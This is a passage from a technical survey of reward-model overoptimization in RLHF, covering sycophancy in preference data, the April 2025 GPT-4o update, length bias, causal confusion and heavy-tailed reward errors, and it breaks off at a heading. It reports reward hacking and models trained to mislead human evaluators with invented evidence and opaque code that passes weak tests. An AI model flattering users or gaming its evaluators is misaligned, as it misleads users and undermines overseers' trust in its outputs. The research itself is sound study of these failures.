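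Best-of-4,096 sampling selected the sycophantic answers, so they could be as far as 7.3 nats from the policy that generated them. Thin coverage may therefore explain some of the reward model's mistakes, but it can't explain those of the crowd-workers. A new round of data collection would add labels from similar people.

Agreeing with a user is an error only when the user is wrong, and earlier studies often didn't measure whether the user was wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it, across three datasets of human comparisons. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the human judges chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

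| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, because it appears where the user is right. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on responses to their own prompts. When those users made an invalid moral claim, they clearly favoured the response that agreed with it. In Community Alignment, which recruited judges in five countries to study differences in values, the judges slightly favoured the response that didn't. The error depends on who judges and what they are asked to do, so a developer can't assume every dataset contains it.

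Automated judges can introduce the same error through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the judge. Some of the judge's scoring guides emphasized a value such as empathy or social harmony, and others played it down. After 1,000 training steps, the guides that emphasized the value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played it down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. Replies that affirm doubtful claims are ordinary text, so thin data is an unlikely explanation, but the experiment did not compare common responses with rare ones.

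Researchers now disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, sided with users' opinions more often after preference training (up from 85% to 92%) but abandoned correct answers under pressure less often (down from 51% to 45%).

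Those models learned directly from comparisons, by DPO or a similar method, so the results don't measure the errors of a separate reward model. They do count against biased labels as the main cause of sycophancy, and they also make thin coverage a less likely cause. If a reference policy is already sycophantic and its responses fill the comparison data, judges have many sycophantic responses to mark down. Sharma and colleagues made a similar point about Claude 2, which was sycophantic before reinforcement learning started. Training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, but it persisted, and some forms, such as repeating a user's mistakes, increased.

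### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

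Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users had responded well.

The trial matters most for the learned-error view because the people in it were judging the new model's own responses. Their feedback had no coverage gap, and it still favoured the sycophantic model. The episode is weaker evidence about the training itself, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the rest.

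### Evaluators misled by trained models

If judges miss the same flaws as the reward model, optimization should produce flawed responses that both rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the text. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

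For the question task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built for that task and another against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
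|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. The question-answering models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. The programming reward did not prevent this even though it correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as strongly as different people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

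Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question task. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. They reran the experiment with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

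When they truncated the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. So truncation alone doesn't explain the original result, which seems to have depended on several details of the setup. Wen replied to the critics that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either.

The critics repeated one of the three settings and did no human study. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, but nobody has shown that this changes the programming result. Wen and colleagues showed that people can approve more wrong answers after a model is trained, but their question-answering results are weak evidence of how often this happens in a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that misleading behavior has occurred in deployed systems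 trained on user feedback.

### Length as a substitute for quality

A reward model can learn errors even from accurate labels. In Zhao's example, judges have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, but the reward model learns to give higher scores for length itself.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and artificially generated dialogues (RLCD). They then grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the learned reward before and after training within each range. Any gain within a range must come from something other than length.

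| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which judges or votes favoured the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of learned reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer responses. The 2% figure is rough, because few responses before and after training had similar lengths, but with a stronger KL penalty the lengths overlapped more and the figure was still only 15%. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. Policies trained with this formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF, and did slightly better than ordinary RLHF on the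 other two datasets. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour longer responses.

The preference for length in the data is small, but a weak, consistent bias can dominate if it is the easiest way to gain reward. A reward model that knew only which response was longer would fit the 55.7% on WebGPT by scoring the longer response just 0.23 points higher. With the KL penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by about 300.

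Their most direct evidence for the learned-error view comes from the training pairs. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs. In the great majority of their high-confidence errors, the models scored the longer response higher when judges had preferred the shorter one. These errors can't come from missing data, because the models had trained on the same comparisons they got wrong.

Balancing the data, by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length vanished, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that won 57% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, the correlation also vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

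### Causal confusion

Relying on length is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates a related failure with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

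*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. Each task had 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward, so the labels were correct. The comparisons covered behaviour from expert to poor, produced by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy.

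| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward also scored each failed policy above the successful one, so the failures weren't due to poor optimization. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a shorter distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed difference keeps falling below zero, so moving the spoon behind the patient's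 head earned more reward than feeding the patient.

### When the reward model cannot represent the true reward

Some errors would remain even if the labels were accurate and the data separated every feature. Suppose people like medium-length answers best, but a reward model can only change its score by the same amount for each step up in length. Accurate judges compare each pairing of short, medium and long answers equally often. However many comparisons they make, the model can't score medium answers highest, because its score can only rise, fall or stay flat as length increases.

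| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.43 |
| Long | 1 | 0.85 |

The reward model ranks the long answer first even with unlimited comparisons between it and the medium answer. Changing the mix of comparisons can change which wrong answer ranks first, but it can't put the medium answer first. If judges compare the medium and long answers more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, the bonus for length becomes a penalty and the short answer ranks first.

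Real reward models are far more flexible than this. Liu and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model) and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Developers normally train the whole network, so the list can also adapt to the comparisons. The more serious limits are probably information the reward model never receives and patterns it fails to learn.

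Tien and colleagues trained a feeding robot with a reward model that couldn't observe the food. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the reward model rather than the robot's ability to do the task. In a scratching task, the reward model had all the information it needed, but more data and a larger network still didn't produce a successful policy. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

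The evidence is thinner for language models. The reward models that never saw the stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case of missing information, since no number of comparisons would have let them check an answer. When the critics restored this defect in their rerun, it kept the policy from learning much but didn't make its accuracy fall as the learned reward rose. A reward model that can't represent the true reward may therefore just be useless. Whether a policy can also exploit it depends on what the model rewards instead.

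### How much of this missing data can explain

Defenders of the coverage view can accept that reward models learn the wrong features and still blame missing data for the harm. They could say, for example, that a preference for length does harm only once the policy writes answers longer than any in the comparisons. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a fixed reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the data. They list length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

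This reply works well for the feeding robot. The learned reward was close to correct in front of the face and wrong behind the head, where there was little data. Comparisons that included movements behind the head would have shown that the signed difference was the wrong feature. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the labels. On the training data, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels, but they were further from it on the states that the trained policy visited.

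The reply works less well for length in text, because preferring longer responses was right only on average. On WebGPT, judges chose the shorter response in about 44% of pairs, and a reward model that follows length gets those pairs wrong without extrapolating. The trained policies also did not always write unusually long answers. On Stack, their answers averaged 257 tokens, compared with 236 in the comparison data. Poor coverage therefore doesn't explain the confident errors on training pairs, though it may still explain extreme padding.

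The reply is partly right about a reward model that can't represent the true reward. Such a model may do well enough on familiar responses and fail badly once the distribution of responses shifts. But in the example with three lengths, it chooses the wrong answer without any shift.

The reply fails when the labels are wrong. If judges prefer an answer that flatters them, the reward model is wrong about that answer wherever it occurs, and more comparisons by the same judges will reinforce the mistake. Experiments that take their labels from a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, can't reveal this problem because their labels are correct by design. A developer could recruit different judges, give them more time or let them check facts. The near absence of a preference for agreement in Community Alignment suggests that such choices matter, but they change which responses are preferred,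 not how many are labeled.

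## The view that picking the highest scores exposes the errors

Thin data and biased labels might each make a particular score wrong. The selection view assumes only that every score has some error. The highest score then tends to be an overestimate, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. On this view, the reward model's accuracy for its highest scores matters, not how far the policy has moved from the data.

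### Best-of-N and what counts as rare

Best-of-N is the natural test case because every candidate comes from the unchanged reference policy. If the reward model learned from that policy's responses, its average error on the candidates stays the same as their number, N, increases. Yet overoptimization still occurs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance commonly rises and then falls as N increases, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by this eventual fall. Gao and colleagues saw this fall with reward models trained on samples from the policy itself.

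Defenders of the coverage view reply that a response drawn once in a thousand samples is thinly covered. Huang and colleagues bound the loss of best-of-N by two terms. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other is √(*N*ε²), the earlier limit on the average error under best-of-N. They attribute its growth to larger samples reaching further into the tail of the reference policy, where they expect the reward model to be less accurate. They also prove that the loss can grow this fast, using an example with errors on responses so improbable that they turn up only when N is large.

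Much of this dispute is about words. Suppose a response scores higher than a share *u* of the reference policy's responses. Best-of-N multiplies its probability by *Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, and averaging the square of that ratio gives the coverage coefficient:

$$C = \int_0^1 N^2 u^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1} \approx \frac{N}{2}$$

The formula holds for any responses, provided no two scores tie. If a reward model scored responses at random, best-of-1,000 would still have a coverage coefficient of 500, even though the winners would be ordinary answers. A large coefficient here therefore means only that selection was strong. If "rare" means "has an unusually high score", the coverage view is true of best-of-N by definition and doesn't explain the errors.

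The two views still disagree about why the winning response scores too high. It might belong to a rare kind of response, such as one in an odd style that judges have seen only a few times. The reward model should then be unreliable on that style in general, including on responses that didn't win, and more comparisons of the style should fix the problem. Or the winner might be an ordinary response whose score happened to be raised by several small errors. Then there is no particular gap in the data to fill, and new data helps only by making the reward model better overall.

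### Independent noise in every score

The simplest version of the selection view treats the learned reward as the true reward plus independent noise. Suppose both are normally distributed with equal variances, and a response scores 4 above the mean. On average, half of that excess comes from noise, so the expected true reward is only 2 above the mean.

For unequal variances, Gao and colleagues give the general formula. With noise that averages zero, it is

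$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2}\,(\hat r - \mu)$$

where μ is the mean reward, σ<sub>r</sub>² the variance of the true reward and σ<sub>z</sub>² the variance of the noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, a score 4 above the mean predicts a true reward only 1 above it.

Applied to best-of-N, with both variances equal to 1 and a mean of 0, the model gives these averages:

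| N | Learned reward of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward if scores had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows from 0 to 2.29 even though the noise is equally large on every response. Selection produces this error even without extrapolation or bias.

But the true reward in the table never falls. The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score always predicts a better response. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't explain the declines they observed. They attribute the declines mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution, which is the coverage view.

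Part of this conclusion holds for any independent noise, even if it isn't normally distributed. A better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach a given score. Favouring higher scores therefore favours better responses, if only slightly, and can't push the average true reward below its starting point.

Real errors are probably not independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that they are. If the true reward has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, then under strong selection the expected true reward changes by (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) for each point of learned reward. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so higher scores predict worse responses. However, in this normally distributed case the expected true reward is a straight line in the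 score, so a slope that is negative at the top is negative everywhere, and optimization would do harm from the first step. For true reward to rise and then fall, the relation between score and quality has to be different at the top.

### When a few errors are enormous

The highest-scoring outputs can differ from the rest if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty then offers no protection, because for any heavy-tailed learned reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

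The construction raises the probability of scoring above a very high cut-off *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. This adds at least about *c* to the average score, because a fraction *c*/*t* of responses now score more than *t*. The KL divergence is roughly *c*/*t* times the logarithm of one over those responses' original probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as the cut-off rises.

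For example, suppose the learned reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and take *c* = 10.

| Cut-off | Share above it, reference policy | Share above it, new policy | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

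A larger *c* would produce a larger gain, and the KL divergence would still tend to zero. If the learned reward were normally distributed with a variance of 1, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

The new policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, so if the true reward has a light tail, its average barely changes, and the whole gain in the reward model's score comes from error. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it makes the policy worse.

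The last column gives the coverage view some support. The KL divergence goes to zero while the coverage coefficient grows without limit, because the policy exploits responses that the reference policy would essentially never write and no dataset would contain. The theorem is a strong argument against using KL divergence to measure distance from the data, but a weak argument against the idea that the exploited errors lie far from the data.

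Kwa and colleagues prove a second result that fits the selection view better. It concerns a system that accepts only responses scoring above some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward but have a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. Quality improves at a moderate threshold, but the improvement is lost at an extreme one because a huge score is almost always due to a huge error. Independent errors can therefore cause a decline, though only back to the starting level. If the errors are independent and have a sufficiently light tail, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward keeps growing as the threshold rises.

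The decline can be worse when errors depend on response quality. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for poorer responses, so strong selection drives the true reward to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the tail is lighter, because a large error then indicates a poor response even more reliably.

### The tails of actual reward models

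To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two public ones, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normal, which implies light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail.

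Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points, a much worse trade-off than the one in the table.

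The evidence covers only two models from before mid-2024, and a search can't cover all of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the theory predicts no overoptimization, yet researchers keep observing it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, since optimization may activate features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. In that case, selection would find the errors, but their cause would be something the reward model had learned or extrapolated wrongly.

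Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 0.5 becomes 0.004. The reward model's training data and its ranking of responses stay the same, so it makes the same choice in every comparison.

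They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for up to 1,500 steps and used a stronger reward model as the measure of true reward. Under a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed once the tail was heavy. It was much more stable when they replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, a family of measures that react more strongly to large density ratios. (The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient.)

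The experiment is good evidence that the size of the top scores matters independently of the data, which didn't change. But the heavy tail was artificial, and it would not have affected best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. Zhang, Li and colleagues also prove that even heavy tails from a broad family can't give best-of-N unlimited learned reward at a fixed *N*. With normally distributed scores the gain grows as √(ln *N*), and with heavier tails as a higher power of ln *N*. This limit applies to the learned reward and doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

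### Errors among the best responses

The damage an error does can also depend on which responses it affects. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025, ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that overoptimization comes mainly from a reward model's inability to tell excellent responses from merely great ones.

In their theory, the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model's scores are spread the same way but shuffled among the responses, so a response worth 0.9 might score 0.6. After optimization with the usual KL penalty, the KL divergence depends only on the penalty weight β, but the average true reward depends on which responses received the top scores. With β = 0.1, 63% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores.

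The table applies their formula to a reward model that ranks half of all responses in reverse order and the other half correctly.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, all correct | True reward, worst half reversed | True reward, best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

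Mistakes among good responses make the true reward rise and then fall during optimization, while those among bad responses hardly matter because the policy soon stops producing them. Responses in the best half of the reference policy's output are common, so the example shows how overoptimization could occur even where data is plentiful. Conversely, a reward model that correctly ranks only the best 10% of responses comes close to the ideal result at a moderate KL divergence.

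The theory assumes the learned reward depends only on a response's quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. It therefore can't describe a reward model that prefers the longer or more flattering of two such answers. It also doesn't explain why a reward model would be wrong about the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* attributes these errors partly to coverage, because excellent responses are rare among the reference policy's samples, which makes comparisons of them hard to collect.

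The experiments used rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, in place of an ordinary reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, a smaller model checked responses against them, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. To improve a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical example, two answers diagnosed a dangerous blood clot and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for calling for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

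The pairs came from a "good" model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a "great" one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a diverse pool of 16 strong models. The table shows the results of training an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of a stronger model of the same size. HealthBench is a benchmark with criteria from medical experts. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 1,000 training prompts, counting ties as errors.

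| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Agreement on stronger responses | Agreement on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

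In longer training runs, policies trained on the first three kinds of rubric peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on rubrics from diverse great pairs declined much later.

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory best. The great pair improved agreement more on strong responses and less on weak ones, and it produced the better policy. The last row fits less well because its rubrics produced the best policy but agreed slightly less often on strong responses than those in the row above. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, although HealthBench provides a more independent check.

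More data from the top end did not help an ordinary reward model in the same way. A Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs from the initial policy gave a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. Training on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead lowered both. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left HealthBench almost unchanged at 0.303, which suggests that the reward model had picked up superficial features that an automated judge scores highly. The extra set had only about 5,000 pairs, and the researchers note that others have succeeded with up to 20 million high-quality samples. At this scale, covering the top end was not enough, and the form of the reward also mattered.

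### How much reward a dataset can support

If reward hacking is a problem of selection under noise, the amount of data should limit how much selection is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out this limit. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a given response suits a given prompt with probability *p*. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, no method can gain more than

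$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two quantities inside the minimum are separate ceilings on the gain. A policy within *K* nats of the reference policy can't gain more than σ√(2*K*), even with perfect knowledge. And *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. No method can do better than finding the best of those, and the maximum of *m* normal variables grows only as √(2 ln *m*). With σ = 1 and *p* = 1, the data ceiling is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

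They tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained a reward model on each of ten dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With each one, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward at any N.

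With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in √*M* explained 80.3% and a straight line in *M* 57.1%. But log *M* explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log *M*) when the labels were noisy. √(log *M*) was statistically significantly better than log *M* only for the two larger reward models. The experiment therefore shows that returns to data diminish very quickly, roughly logarithmically, but only weakly supports the exact formula.

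The experiment also differs from the theory in what *M* measures. The researchers increased *M* by adding prompts and kept 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Larger datasets therefore covered a wider range of subjects but didn't cover any one more densely. The test prompts were new, so judges had compared none of the responses that best-of-N chose from, and all the gain came from generalization. Under the theory, a response without comparisons can't contribute to the gain, and generalization is represented only through the constant *p*.

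To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A response that no judge has compared gets the overall average. For any policy trained on such a reward model, the expected true reward equals the expected learned reward. Raising one therefore raises the other, however hard the policy optimizes, and the policy can't hack the reward. In this setting, true reward can decline only if the scores differ from these expectations, either because the reward model extrapolates wrongly to responses without comparisons or because it gives too much weight to a few noisy labels.

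In the simple noise model, the correction would reduce a score of 4 to 2. If every score were equally noisy, this would change the predictions but not the ranking, so best-of-N would return the same response. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the true reward has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Response A scores 4 with a noise variance of 3, and response B scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their expected true rewards are 1.0 and 1.6, so the system should return B, but picking the highest score returns A. This mistake is avoidable, and it happens because A's score is noisier than B's. One possible cause of the extra noise is a shortage of comparisons involving responses like A.

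## Does true reward fall because the policy leaves the data?

On the coverage view, true reward falls because optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the comparisons, where the reward model is less accurate. If so, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses should decline as the policy moves, and true reward should fall little while the policy stays near the data. On the other two views, true reward can fall even if accuracy doesn't, because the policy exploits errors that were present before it moved.

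### The curve that needs explaining

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, the true reward rose and then fell under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The curves followed two simple formulas, in which *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and *R* is the gain in true reward:

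$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Each method has its own fitted constants *a* and *b*, which also vary with the reward model's size and training data. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the policy improves at first and *b* sets how strong the later decline is. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, best-of-N peaks at 4 nats, or about N = 150, and loses the whole gain by 16 nats, or about N = 24 million. Halving *b* doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 16 nats.

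Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then tested it by running the experiment up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it fit the new results.

Larger reward models led to less overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fit reward models of every size, while *b* shrank as the models grew. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons brought no improvement over one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons did much better.

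Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on extrapolation, but they didn't measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's later responses, so their explanation remains an interpretation of the curves.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. If KL divergence measured how far the policy had left the data, and that distance determined the errors, true reward should have peaked at similar KL divergences for both methods. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when plotted against the learned reward, as the selection view would suggest. However, a policy can change in ways that increase its KL divergence without affecting either the learned or the true reward, so the mismatch may only show that KL divergence is a poor measure of coverage. Distance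 did matter consistently within a single method, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but the best-of-N formula, which is quadratic in *d*, fitted about equally well. Many processes could produce a curve that rises and falls, so the fit is weak evidence about the cause.

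The differences between models are more informative, because all the models trained on the same comparisons and the amount of data therefore can't explain why they differ. Models of 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost immediately, while those of 6.9 billion could move further from their starting point before they declined. One of the three methods, IPO, aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses instead of widening it without limit. With IPO, the largest models showed little or no overoptimization.

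Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether policies whose implied rewards predicted preferences more accurately wrote better summaries. They found little or no correlation for DPO and one of the other methods. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### What a gold model cannot show

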